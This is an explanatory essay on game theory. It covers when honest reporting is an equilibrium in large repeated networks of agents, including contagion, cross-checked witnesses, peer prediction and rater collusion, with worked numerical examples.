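# Honest reporting as an equilibrium in large repeated networks of agents

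## What does it mean for honest reporting to be an equilibrium?

In many groups nobody sees every interaction, so members rely on one another's reports to learn who cooperated and who cheated. A report is a message that one agent sends to others about its own conduct, a partner's conduct or something it observed, and it is honest if it matches what the agent knows. In game theory, honest reporting is an equilibrium when telling the truth is each agent's best strategy, provided that the others also tell the truth and that all of them will keep dealing with one another. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs, as long as they have goals and respond to incentives.

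On a large online marketplace such as eBay, a buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once. Each sees only its own trades, and courts rarely take up a dispute as small as a camera that arrives broken. The rating system restrains the seller, because a bad rating from one buyer leads some later buyers to stay away. But Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, asks why two parties who will never meet again should rate each other accurately, or rate at all. A disappointed buyer may even have a reason to keep quiet. When eBay let both sides rate each other, a seller could answer a bad rating with another, and Wolitzky cites a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of trades in 2006 and 2007 that found strong signs that sellers did so. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers receive ratings.

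### The repeated game

The standard model strips this market down to a few numbers. There are N agents, and N is even. In every round they pair off at random, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side either cooperates (ships a working camera, say) or defects. An agent's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −L |
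| Agent defects | 1 + G | 0 |

G is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and L is what that cooperator loses. Both are positive, and G is less than 1 + L, so two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator. If the agents play only once, each does better by defecting whatever its partner does, so both defect and earn 0.

In a repeated game, agents play the same game again and again, so they can reward or punish today's conduct in later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. We can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round, as Camera and Gioffré (2014) do in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*; at δ = 0.99 the game then lasts 100 rounds on average. An agent's continuation payoff is the total discounted payoff it expects from the next round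 onward. If the agent expects mutual cooperation forever, this is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ), or 99 when δ is 0.99.

The last ingredient is private monitoring, which means each agent sees only some of what happens. Here it sees the actions in its own matches. Suppose for now that it also recognises and remembers its partners.

### When only the victim punishes

In the first case, everyone sees everything, with G = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. A seller that cheats gains 0.5 once, but loses a continuation payoff of 99 if the whole market then refuses to cooperate with it. A seller therefore does better by not cheating, regardless of the size of the market.

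Now take away the shared knowledge, so that only the victim punishes. In any later round the cheater meets its victim with probability 1/(N−1), and when it does it earns 0 instead of 1. The expected loss is therefore the old one divided by N−1, and cooperation requires

δ / ((1−δ)(N−1)) ≥ G.

With 100 agents the left side is 1.00, above 0.5. With 400 it is about 0.25, so an agent gains by cheating. The limit is 198 agents. Agents in both markets are equally patient and face the same temptation, but a cheater in the large market can expect not to meet its victim again for a long time.

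Reports can close the gap, and by this arithmetic few are needed. If m agents, including the victim, refuse to cooperate with the cheater from the next round on, the cheater loses m times as much as if only the victim refused. In the market of 400, three agents are enough, so the victim has to convince two others. In a market of 10,000, it takes 51 agents. But a false accusation does as much damage as a true one if other agents believe it. In the market of 400, an honest seller loses about 0.25 for each agent that wrongly shuns it.

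### Contagion: enforcement without reports

Economists have found a way to sustain cooperation without reports. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) study an even harsher setting, in which agents know only their own experience and cannot recognise past partners. Each agent cooperates until it sees a defection, then defects against everyone. Its later partners see this and start defecting too, until cooperation collapses across the whole group and the original cheater has nobody left to exploit. This is called the contagion strategy. It is a drastic form of community enforcement, in which agents punish a cheater that did not cheat them.

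The collapse is quick. Camera and Gioffré point out that the number of defectors can at most double each round, so a group of 400 could collapse completely after nine rounds. They also show that a defector's payoff depends on how many cooperators it can still expect to meet. A rough calculation for 400 agents at δ = 0.99, which treats the spread as if it always ran at its average pace, gives about eight. The defector collects 1.5 from each, or 12 in all, while an agent that keeps cooperating gets 100. Contagion therefore easily deters defection in a market where punishment by the victim alone fell short by half.

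Whether agents would actually carry out the threat depends on which notion of equilibrium one uses. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep to theirs. Contagion meets this condition for any G and L if agents are patient enough. Sequential equilibrium also requires each agent's strategy to be its best choice after events that nobody expected, given reasonable beliefs about how they came about. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that contagion can fail this requirement. An agent that meets a defector in the first round will think that defection has barely begun to spread. Cooperating a little longer slows the spread, and a patient agent may prefer that to punishing.

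Kandori's solution needs L to be large, so that an agent loses too much by cooperating with a defector for delaying the spread of defection to be worthwhile. The L required becomes implausibly large as the group grows. Ellison softened the punishment instead. After any round, a random draw that everyone can see may trigger an amnesty, and all agents return to cooperation. He set the odds so that an agent that has seen only cooperation is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An agent that has seen a defection then prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference when there are already others.

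The amnesty also lets a group recover from the occasional mistake. It does not help against a bad type, an agent that defects whatever the incentives, because such an agent restarts the contagion in the first round after every amnesty. Ellison wrote that with one "crazy" player of this sort "contagious strategies would not support cooperation". *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) takes this remark as a starting point for its proof that bad types rule out cooperation in large anonymous groups. If each of 400 agents has a 1% chance of being a bad type, the chance that the group contains at least one is 98%.

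Contagion has a second weakness, which matters directly for markets. It works in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting brings an immediate gain, so punishing others requires no sacrifice. *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2010) studies buyers who choose between a high-priced and a low-priced product and sellers who choose how much effort to make. A buyer who has just received shoddy work will almost certainly meet a different seller next time, one who still makes an effort. If she switches to the low-priced product, she gives up a good purchase and causes another seller to stop making an effort. In a large market she therefore has no reason to punish, and simple contagion never starts. The paper sustains cooperation by adding long trust-building phases, which delay punishment until buyers can believe that defection is already widespread. One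 may doubt that a real market would arrive at this arrangement on its own.

Through contagion, agents learn only that somebody defected. A report can also identify the defector, which makes ostracism possible, where agents refuse to cooperate with the known cheater but continue to cooperate with everyone else.

### What an equilibrium claim covers

Messages in these models are either cheap talk or evidence. Cheap talk can be false, and sending it has no direct effect on payoffs. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020), it is the conversation two partners have before they act. Evidence can be withheld but not invented. For example, a buyer who forwards signed delivery receipts can leave out one that embarrasses her, but she cannot forge a new one. Silence is therefore a concern with both kinds of message, but false accusations are a concern only with cheap talk.

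Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent gains by lying or keeping quiet when all the others are honest. This condition covers false accusations, since an agent could send one in any round. But it doesn't establish whether a real victim would speak up, because when every agent is rational and the equilibrium is cooperative, nobody cheats and there are no victims. A model can therefore have a Nash equilibrium in which the fear of reports deters everyone from cheating, even though a victim, if there ever were one, would rather say nothing. Sequential equilibrium rules out this possibility, so theories of reporting should usually require it.

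Both notions consider only one deviator at a time, so neither protects against groups. Two agents who agree to praise each other, or to denounce a third, may both gain. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) describes a result of Ben-Porath and Kahneman in which agents make public announcements about those they observe. Very patient agents can then sustain cooperation if at least two others observe each agent, because the community can punish observers whose announcements conflict. But two observers who agree on the same lie beforehand can avoid this punishment, since their announcements match.

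The existence of an honest equilibrium also doesn't mean that a group will be in it. If buyers ignore all ratings, a rating changes nothing, and raters may as well write anything. If they do, the buyers are right to ignore them. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. With cheap talk, one always exists beside the honest equilibrium, because adding meaningless messages to any equilibrium of the game without messages produces one. In the market of 400, the underlying equilibrium could be universal defection, which is an equilibrium at every discount factor. It is partly an empirical question whether a population ends up in the honest equilibrium or the babbling one. Babbling is harder to sustain when messages contain evidence, since a reader has little reason to disregard a receipt that she knows is genuine.

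It also matters whom the report is about. An agent that reports on itself usually knows the truth but has an interest in distorting it. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who can add signals to their own records or remove them, and finds that those with sufficiently long lives almost never cooperate, whereas a long horizon usually helps cooperation. Part of the reason is that agents can escape punishment by erasing bad marks from their records.

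An agent that reports on its partner knows what the partner did, but it may misreport to get revenge, avoid retaliation, or hide its own defection. An outside observer may have no stake in the report but may be mistaken. For example, a neighbour who sees a crushed parcel on the doorstep may honestly blame the seller when the courier was at fault. Models that reward honesty can only reward agents for reporting what they believe, so noisy observation leaves errors in the record even when every incentive works.

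### Strict incentives and indifference

An agent has a strict incentive to be honest if every other report would leave it worse off, and a weak one if no lie would do better but some lie would do equally well. Both satisfy the definition of equilibrium, and many of the most general theorems establish only weak incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky, for instance, need agents to pass on what they know about other players' past behaviour. They get honest reports by arranging the strategies so that the reporter's own continuation payoff is the same whether the other player is rewarded or punished, which leaves the reporter indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

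How reassuring this is depends on what the model leaves out. Suppose an agent's continuation payoff is 20 after an honest report and 19.7 after the best lie. It will stay honest unless a bribe or a grudge makes lying worth over 0.3 more to it. If both reports lead to 20, the smallest bribe is enough to make it lie, and so is losing 0.01 by writing the true report. Mathematical constructions often use this kind of indifference because the agent's choice then no longer depends on its beliefs about what others have seen, which can be extremely complicated to work out under private monitoring.

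Some theorists avoid it for that reason. Deb and González-Díaz stress that players in their construction have strict incentives both in the normal course of play and after a deviation, and *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) restricts its analysis of the prisoner's dilemma to strict equilibria. But strictness requires something that makes honesty better than lying for each agent. For a buyer and a seller who expect to trade again, the value of their relationship may be enough. A bystander who merely saw what happened has no such incentive, so some payment or penalty has to depend on what it reports.

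## Why would an agent with nothing at stake report truthfully?

A witness has no reason to lie if its continuation payoff is the same whatever it reports. The group can still use the witness's report to punish a seller that cheated, as long as the witness bears none of the punishment and receives none of the proceeds.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, used this idea to prove folk theorems. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that leave each of them better off than some benchmark, such as the equilibrium of the game played once. In both papers, each player sees only a noisy private signal of what the others did, and the players then make public announcements.

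Kandori and Matsushima's leading example is secret price cutting in a cartel. The firms have agreed on a high price, but each sees only its own sales. A bad month may mean that a rival gave secret discounts or that demand was weak, and another firm may have had a good month at the same time. The firms could compare sales figures, but any firm could lie about its own. Sugaya (2012) points out in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that truth-telling is hard to motivate here because no precise evidence exposes a lie.

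### Letting third parties decide

Take three firms, A, B and C. Firm A gains 1 in any month in which it secretly cuts its price. C's sales are low in 20% of months if A keeps to the agreement and in 60% if A cheats. Suppose A loses 3 whenever C announces low sales. Cheating then costs A an extra 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it gains.

But A also loses 0.6 a month on average when it behaves, because C sometimes has low sales anyway. The firms can avoid wasting this by giving B what A loses, and they don't need cash to do it. For instance, A can leave some customers to B in later months, which lowers A's continuation payoff and raises B's. C's own payoff is the same whatever it announces.

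*Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) explains that both 1998 papers use transfers of this kind, in which neither the payer's nor the payee's announcements can affect the amount. This requires at least three players, because with only two firms, B would be the sole witness against A and would also collect the payment.

The transfer tempts B to cut its own price, because that lowers C's sales and B now profits when they are low. Kandori and Matsushima therefore assume that the remaining players can use their signals to statistically distinguish a deviation by A from a deviation by B. According to Obara, if A and B have two actions each, this typically requires the others to have at least three possible signals between them. "Low" and "normal" sales are only two, but if C also knows whether it lost customers in the east, where A sells, or in the west, where B sells, the firms can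 make A pay only for losses in the east.

Compte instead assumes that each player has at least two non-overlapping sets of monitors, none of which includes the player itself. He also assumes that signals are independent given the actions, so a player cannot infer from its own signal what the others saw. With three or more players, he proves a folk theorem whose benchmark is the equilibrium of the one-shot game. With two players, he shows only that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

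### Why delaying the reports helps

When no other agent can receive what a punished agent loses, punishment destroys value, and because signals are noisy, innocent agents are punished too. Compte's remedy is for players to withhold their observations for several rounds and then announce them all at once.

With the same odds as before, suppose the group punishes A after every bad signal. The punishment must be at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 to deter cheating, so an innocent A loses 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per round on average. Now suppose the group waits three rounds and punishes A only if all three signals were bad. The chance of this is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if A is innocent and 0.2² × 0.6, or 2.4%, if A cheats once. The punishment must therefore be at least 1/0.016 = 62.5, but an innocent A's expected loss is still 0.5, now over three rounds instead of one. Longer blocks reduce the loss per round further.

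Longer blocks also require much harsher punishments. At δ = 0.99, an agent that expects a payoff of 1 in every later round has 99 to lose. That is enough for blocks of three rounds, but blocks of four would need a punishment of 312.5 (ignoring discounting within the block). This is one reason the theorems require such patient players.

The reports have to stay secret until the block ends. If C announced a good first month, A would know that it could no longer be punished in this block and would cheat in the other two. Compte assumes independent signals because A might otherwise work out C's result from its own, for example if a good month for A made one for C more likely.

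Sugaya illustrates the problem with a player who sees a good signal on 60% of days if its partner cooperates and on 30% if the partner defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over a year the player can expect 219 good signals if the partner always cooperates and about 110 if it always defects. Punishing a partner even after 250 good signals would mean punishing cooperators far too often. But if the partner could tell that the count had already reached 250, it could defect for the rest of the year without being punished.

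Exact independence is a strong assumption, since firms in one market face the same recessions. Obara notes that even slight correlation can become a serious obstacle as the blocks get longer. His construction allows for correlation by adjusting the odds of a bad mark, so that a player that behaves well expects the same chance of punishment whatever it has seen.

### Gossip in a donation game

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same indifference in a much simpler game, as groundwork for experiments with large language model agents. In each round, agents pair off at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can keep its money or pay c to give the recipient a larger amount, b. Only the two of them see what the donor does. The recipient then broadcasts a message about the donor to the whole group. Everyone switches roles for the next round, and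 no pair meets twice.

The game must have no known final round. If it had one, the last donors would have no reason to give, so the donors before them would have none either, and so on back to the start. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that without gossip, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Their argument assumes that other agents react only to public information, which leaves out contagion.

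With gossip, they propose the following strategy. A donor gives unless someone has publicly reported the recipient as a defector, and a recipient always reports truthfully. A donor that gives now will be a recipient in the next round, then a donor again, and so on. Its total payoff is

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

If it refuses instead, it saves c, but the recipient reports it and nobody gives to it again. It also stops giving, so its total is 0. Giving is at least as good if δb ≥ c, that is, if

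δ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold for δ is 0.2. At δ = 0.2, the donor gives up 1 now for a later benefit of 5 that it weights at 0.2, so it breaks even. By following the strategy, it would lose about 0.5 at δ = 0.1 and gain 18.4 at δ = 0.9.

The threshold is far lower than the patience required in the earlier market examples. It doesn't depend on the number of agents, because every future partner hears the report and a cheater can't go unrecognized even in a large population. Strictly alternating the roles also lowers the threshold, because a donor receives its reward in the next round. If a coin toss decided the roles each round, the same strategy would require δ to be at least 1/3.

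Donors decide whether to give to the recipient by looking at reports about its own conduct as a donor, and it will never again meet the agent it is reporting on, so its payoff is the same whatever it broadcasts. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that the recipient cannot gain by lying. It would not lose by lying either.

### Two gaps in the proof

Zhu and colleagues present the result as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which, like a sequential equilibrium, must still hold after someone has cheated. The strategy as they state it does not meet this requirement in two places.

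A donor that meets a reported defector is supposed to refuse to give, but the recipient will then truthfully broadcast that this donor defected. At δ = 0.9, refusing would save the donor 1 but lose it 19.4 in future payoffs, so it would give and the defector would go unpunished. Under the strategy, a reported defector is also supposed to keep giving to recipients with clean records, although nobody will ever give to it again. Zhu and colleagues count its payoff as 0 whatever it does, but each gift lowers its payoff by 1, so it would stop giving.

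A milder rule closes both gaps. An agent is in good standing if, in its latest turn as donor, it gave to a recipient in good standing or refused one in bad standing. Otherwise it is in bad standing. All donors, whatever their own standing, give to recipients in good standing and refuse the others. The reports are public, so everyone can work out each agent's standing. A donor who refuses a recipient in good standing saves c but forfeits b in the next round, so giving is best if δb ≥ c, as before. A donor who gives to a recipient in bad standing loses c and also forfeits b, so donors prefer to refuse. The proposition therefore still holds with the same threshold, c/b, and recipients are still indifferent about what they report.

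### Punishing everyone or only the accused

Zhu and colleagues prove a companion result, in which everybody sees every action, with a harsher punishment where all agents defect forever after one defection. In the game with gossip, agents ostracize only the reported donor. This choice determines how much a sender loses by reporting. The figures below assume c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.9, with permanent punishment in both cases.

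| | Everyone stops giving | Only the accused is shunned |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false report to the accused | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Cost of a false report to the accuser | 16.6 | 0 |
| Cost of a true report to the victim | 16.6 | 0 |

If an accusation makes everyone stop cooperating, an agent has a strong reason not to accuse its donor falsely, because it would lose the benefits of future cooperation too. But a real victim would lose the same benefits by telling the truth. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2005), in *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games*, observe that players will not want to reveal anything that might trigger mutual punishment, and Compte makes a similar point about sanctions that also hurt the player who triggers them. If victims keep quiet, donors can defect without being punished, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter them.

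Under collective punishment, a single mistaken accusation also ends cooperation for good. In a group of 400, recipients send 200 reports a round. If one report in a thousand wrongly accuses a donor, the first such error occurs after five or six rounds on average. Under ostracism, the same error excludes one innocent agent. If standing depends only on the latest turn, that agent misses a single donation, worth 4.5 when discounted to the round of the report.

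So ostracism seems clearly better for a large group. Its drawback, shown by the two zeros in the table, is that although a victim has no reason to hide the truth, a liar has no reason to tell it.

### How little it takes to break the tie

Suppose a donor keeps its money and then, before the recipient reports, offers the recipient 0.01 to broadcast that the donor gave. The recipient has already lost the 5, and its continuation payoff is 16.6 after either message, so it does better to take the bribe. The donor saves 0.99 and keeps its good reputation. If every donor does this, nobody cooperates and recipients get 0.01 instead of 5, but the public record lists every donor as having given.

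This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the game doesn't let agents pay each other for reports. In most real settings, though, somebody could offer to pay for one.

A grudge can also lead a recipient to lie. Under permanent ostracism, a recipient that would enjoy harming its donor even slightly can make the donor lose 19.4 without losing anything itself. If reporting takes any effort, a recipient does better to stay silent. If the group takes silence to mean that the donor gave, donors can keep their money without being shunned, but if it takes silence as an accusation, it will shun donors who did give.

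Even a small change in the matching breaks the tie between lying and reporting honestly. Suppose that the 400 agents use the milder rule but can meet the same partner again. In the round after a false accusation, the accused is the recipient in bad standing and the accuser is a donor. If they meet, which happens with probability 1/200, the accuser can refuse without blame and save 1. At δ = 0.9 the lie is worth 0.0045 to the accuser, which is tiny but more than the zero it gets from reporting honestly.

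Even a slight dislike of lying can also break the tie in favour of honesty. If agents dislike lying by just 0.01, they tell the truth until someone offers them more than that. Indifference is therefore a reasonable assumption for witnesses whom nobody has an interest in influencing, but a poor one for a recipient whose report decides whether the donor keeps future payoffs worth 19.4.

A penalty much smaller than 19.4 would be enough to make honesty robust here. A donor gains only 1 by refusing, so if lying reduced the recipient's payoff by more than 1, the donor could not compensate the recipient and still gain. Theorists reply that such penalties are possible when agents' signals are correlated, because the group can then compare reports. In Obara's construction, a liar expects its announcement to look odd compared with the others. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated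 Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), two players tell the truth because that makes their messages most likely to agree.

Checking agents' reports against each other requires correlated signals. Compte assumed independent signals, which give the group nothing to check a report against. Checking also requires a second witness besides the recipient, because in the donation game only the donor and the recipient know what happened, and the donor will say that it gave whether or not it did.

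## Can reports be checked against one another?

A group can give a witness a strict incentive to be honest if somebody else saw the same act. Suppose B and C both see what A does, and each announces it publicly without knowing what the other will announce. If both announce that A cheated, the group punishes A. If their announcements conflict, the group punishes B and C. As long as C is honest, B can avoid this punishment only by telling the truth, and the same is true of C if B is honest.

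Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that two observers per player are enough to support a wide range of payoffs in sequential equilibrium. As the discount factor approaches 1, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The group can deter lying without knowing who lied, although a third observer would let it identify a lone liar by majority. Such punishment would hurt an honest witness along with the liar, but this never happens in equilibrium because nobody lies.

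Witnesses also have to observe what they report. If A always cooperates, B can announce cooperation in every round without watching A, and its reports will always match C's. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, study agents who can observe each other perfectly but only at a cost. They show that with public announcements, a sequential equilibrium can still achieve any payoffs in the interior of the same set.

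Reports are harder to check against one another when observers make mistakes. Suppose A cheats in one round in 1,000, and B and C each independently misread 1% of rounds. If B sees a defection, the chance that A really cheated is only about 9%, because B misreads rounds much more often than A cheats. B should therefore expect C to announce cooperation with a probability of about 90%. If the group punishes every conflict between reports, B does better to announce cooperation too, and the group won't find out when A really cheats.

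### Cheating that no single agent can see

In the two-witness argument, each observer knows, or thinks it knows, what A did. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, show that comparing reports can reveal cheating even when no single agent has any evidence of it.

In the main example, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner loses 1. After each round, each player privately receives one of two signals, and both signals are equally likely whatever the players do. A player therefore learns nothing about its partner from its own signal. But the two players' signals almost always match if both cooperated, and match only half the time otherwise.

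Awaya and Krishna derive this pattern from players who gather information about the world. For example, suppose two inspectors are assigned the same batches of parts, and half the batches are bad. An inspector who tests a batch judges it correctly 99% of the time, and one who skips the test guesses. If both test, they agree on 98% of batches. If either guesses, they agree on 50%.

Without communication, the players cannot cooperate at any discount factor, because a defection changes nothing that the partner sees and so the partner cannot respond to it. If the players can announce their signals after every round, they can cooperate until two announcements differ and then defect forever. At δ = 0.9 and with the inspectors' figures, a player that follows this strategy expects a total payoff of 16.9. If it defects once, it gains 1 immediately, but the announcements will differ with probability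 1/2 whatever it says, and its expected total falls to 10.6.

Honest reporting is also strictly better. A player that has cooperated and then misreports its signal raises the chance of a mismatch from 2% to 98%. Awaya and Krishna put the second figure at one half, which is correct for a player that announces a signal at random. Two players are enough here, whereas Compte, and Kandori and Matsushima, needed a third to judge the other two. However, honest players also disagree once in 50 rounds on average, and the first mismatch ends their cooperation for good, so their expected payoff is 16.9 instead of the 20 they would get from cooperating forever.

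A second example by Awaya and Krishna reverses the pattern, so that signals match when both players defect and are unrelated otherwise. Comparing reports is now useless, because a player can defect and announce a random signal, which will be unrelated to its partner's signal, just as if it had cooperated. Comparison can work only if cooperation produces the closer match, since players can always make their reports noisier but can't make them match a signal they know nothing about.

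### Peer prediction

Paying reporters for agreement would not give a witness who saw something rare a reason to report it, because the witness expects other reporters to disagree. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solves this problem with peer prediction, which pays a reporter according to how well its report predicts what another reporter will say.

Several raters try the same product and report their experiences to a centre, which never learns the product's true quality. In Miller and colleagues' example, the product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A rater has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. These numbers are the prior, and everyone knows them. Before anyone tries the product, the chance of a good experience is 0.65.

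After a bad experience, a rater lowers her estimate of the chance of high quality from 0.5 to 0.21. She now puts the chance that another rater has a good experience at 0.54, compared with 0.71 if her own experience had been good. If the centre paid her only for agreeing with the other rater, she would report a good experience even after a bad one, because she thinks the other rater is more likely to have a good experience (0.54) than a bad one (0.46).

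The centre instead makes this calculation for her. It takes her report, works out the probability of each report that a second rater might make, and waits for the second rater's actual report. Her score is

ln g(second rater's report | her report),

where g is the probability that the centre gave to the report that actually came in. This is the logarithmic scoring rule. It is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster's expected score is highest only if the forecast matches her real beliefs.

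Suppose the second rater is honest. After a bad experience, the first rater believes that the second will report "good" with probability 0.54. If she reports "bad", the centre forecasts 0.54 as well, and her expected score is

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she reports "good", the centre forecasts 0.71, which she considers too high, and her expected score is

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

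So honest reporting is the first rater's strict best reply when the second rater reports honestly. The proof works for any number of possible experiences, provided that each leads to a different belief about what the second rater will report, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. The first rater doesn't have to do any arithmetic as long as she trusts the centre to do it properly.

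The centre can multiply all scores by the same positive number without changing which report is best. In this example, multiplying by 20 makes honesty worth over 1 more than lying, and the centre can choose a multiple large enough to make up for the effort of trying the product. It can also add a constant so that no payment is negative. A group without money could reward reporters with more cooperation in later rounds, much as one firm in the cartel left customers to another.

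Scoring is also harder when reports arrive one after another. If the centre scores each rater against the next, the last rater has nobody to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. The rater before her then has no reason either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues prevent this by scoring the last three raters in a ring (with ten raters, 8 against 9, 9 against 10 and 10 against 8) and keeping their reports secret until all three are in.

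### The plumber example

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) uses a simpler payment rule with the same effect. In one example, Alice hires a plumber, Bob, and believes he is good with probability 0.8 and otherwise bad. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, so Alice expects good work with probability 0.75.

If Bob does good work, Alice becomes 96% sure that he is a good plumber and thinks his next client has an 87% chance of being satisfied. If he does bad work, these figures fall to 32% and 39%. The centre pays Alice only if her report matches the other client's. Two positive reports earn her $1.54, and two negative ones earn her $2.62. If the other client is honest, Alice's expected payments are as follows.

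| Bob's work | Alice reports good work | Alice reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty is worth exactly $1 more to Alice in both cases. Negative reports have to pay more because matches between them are less likely.

The same adjustment helps a witness who saw a rare defection. If defection occurs in one round in 1,000 and witnesses misread 1% of rounds, honesty is strictly best when the reward for two matching accusations is between about 9 and 99 times the reward for two matching reports of cooperation.

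But this works only if A sometimes cheats. If B is certain that A always cooperates, it will attribute any defection it sees to its own mistake, and since mistakes are independent, it learns nothing about what C saw. No payment based on C's report can then give B a strict incentive to report the defection. Both papers avoid this case by assuming that quality is fixed, and Miller and colleagues warn that sellers who vary their service strategically might break the correlation between ratings. Cooperation in a repeated game depends on such strategic conduct. Peer prediction therefore works better in a group that wants to identify its bad types than in one whose members are all known to cooperate.

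### When agreement pays better than honesty

If every client reports bad work whatever Bob does, all reports match and each client earns $2.62. If they all report good work, each earns $1.54. Honest clients earn only $1.40 on average, because their experiences sometimes differ. In both uninformative cases, a client who reported anything else would earn nothing, so these are equilibria too.

Jurca and Faltings show that in every scheme of this kind that compares a report with just one other, clients can earn more by all making the same report than by reporting honestly. Honest clients sometimes receive the payment for two positive reports, sometimes the payment for two negative ones and sometimes neither, so on average they earn less than the larger of the two payments. Clients who all make the better-paid report receive the larger payment every time.

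This is worse than a babbling equilibrium, where agents earn no more by lying than by being honest. In the plumber example, clients earn the most by ruining Bob's reputation. If the group of witnesses pays 20 times as much for matching accusations, two witnesses who always accuse A earn 20 per round, compared with about 1 if they are honest.

Jurca and Faltings's remedy is to use at least four reports and stop rewarding unanimity. In the plumber example, one scheme that works pays $13 for a negative report if exactly two of the other three are negative, and $6.50 for a positive report if exactly two of the other three are positive. Honest clients earn about $1.90 each on average, while clients who all report the same thing earn nothing. A tiny reward for contradicting a unanimous group is enough to break up their agreement. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all clients follow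 the same fixed rule.

Clients can still do better if they can assign each other different roles. If three of them always report good work and the fourth always reports bad work, the three earn $6.50 each and the fourth almost nothing. Jurca and Faltings argue that the fourth would refuse to take part because it earns more when everyone is honest, and they adjust the small rewards so that it would also gain by abandoning its assigned role. This is convincing for clients who meet once, but if the same four rate plumbers every week, they can take turns in the losing role and average $4.88 each.

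Two of Jurca and Faltings's impossibility results apply however many reports the centre collects. If agents can share their observations before they report, no payment scheme can make honesty strictly best for all of them, because an agent that already knows the other reports will pick the answer that pays more. And if all the reporters collude and can pay each other, they will choose whichever reports bring in the most money, true or not. But with four reports and no side payments, Jurca and Faltings find that honesty is the only equilibrium for three colluders if the fourth reporter is sure to be honest, even though the centre doesn't know which one that is.

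### Comparing reports across many tasks

Another repair uses the fact that raters usually judge more than one task. For tasks with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed rewarding a rater when her report agrees with another rater's on the same task, and penalizing her when her report on one task agrees with the other's report on a different task. On balance, she gains only from agreement beyond what they would reach by habit.

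Suppose two clients each rate several plumbers from the same pool as Bob, and a match counts for 1. Honest clients agree 80.5% of the time about the same plumber and 62.5% of the time about two different plumbers, because most work is good. Each therefore earns the difference, 0.18 on average. Clients who always report that the work was good agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn 0. The centre doesn't need to know how common good plumbers are, whereas Miller and colleagues' centre needs the full prior. Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers.

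Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) objected that raters can also coordinate on an easily observed feature of the task that is unrelated to quality. For example, two clients could report good work whenever the plumber's name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If half of all plumbers have such names, the clients' reports always match when they rate the same plumber and match half the time when they rate different plumbers. Each client earns 0.5 without inspecting the work, nearly three times as much as an honest client.

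It is still unclear how likely raters are to find such a rule. They would have to agree on it somehow, whereas honesty is an obvious rule that nobody needs to propose. But a shallow rule takes less effort than honest rating, and agents that rate thousands of tasks have many chances to learn which ratings are rewarded.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever strategies the others use. Because the correct answer is unavailable, they use a noisy estimate built from other people's reports and correct for its errors. They test the method on data from human forecasters. The correction works only if other people's reports contain some information about the correct answer, so it cannot help if everyone else chooses reports by alphabetical order.

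### How large a penalty do occasional checks need?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose checking a few reports against the truth and ignoring whether reports agree with one another. A rater whose report may be checked has a reason to be honest no matter what the other raters do. Gao et al. argue that if the centre also uses peer prediction, it must check more reports to keep honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

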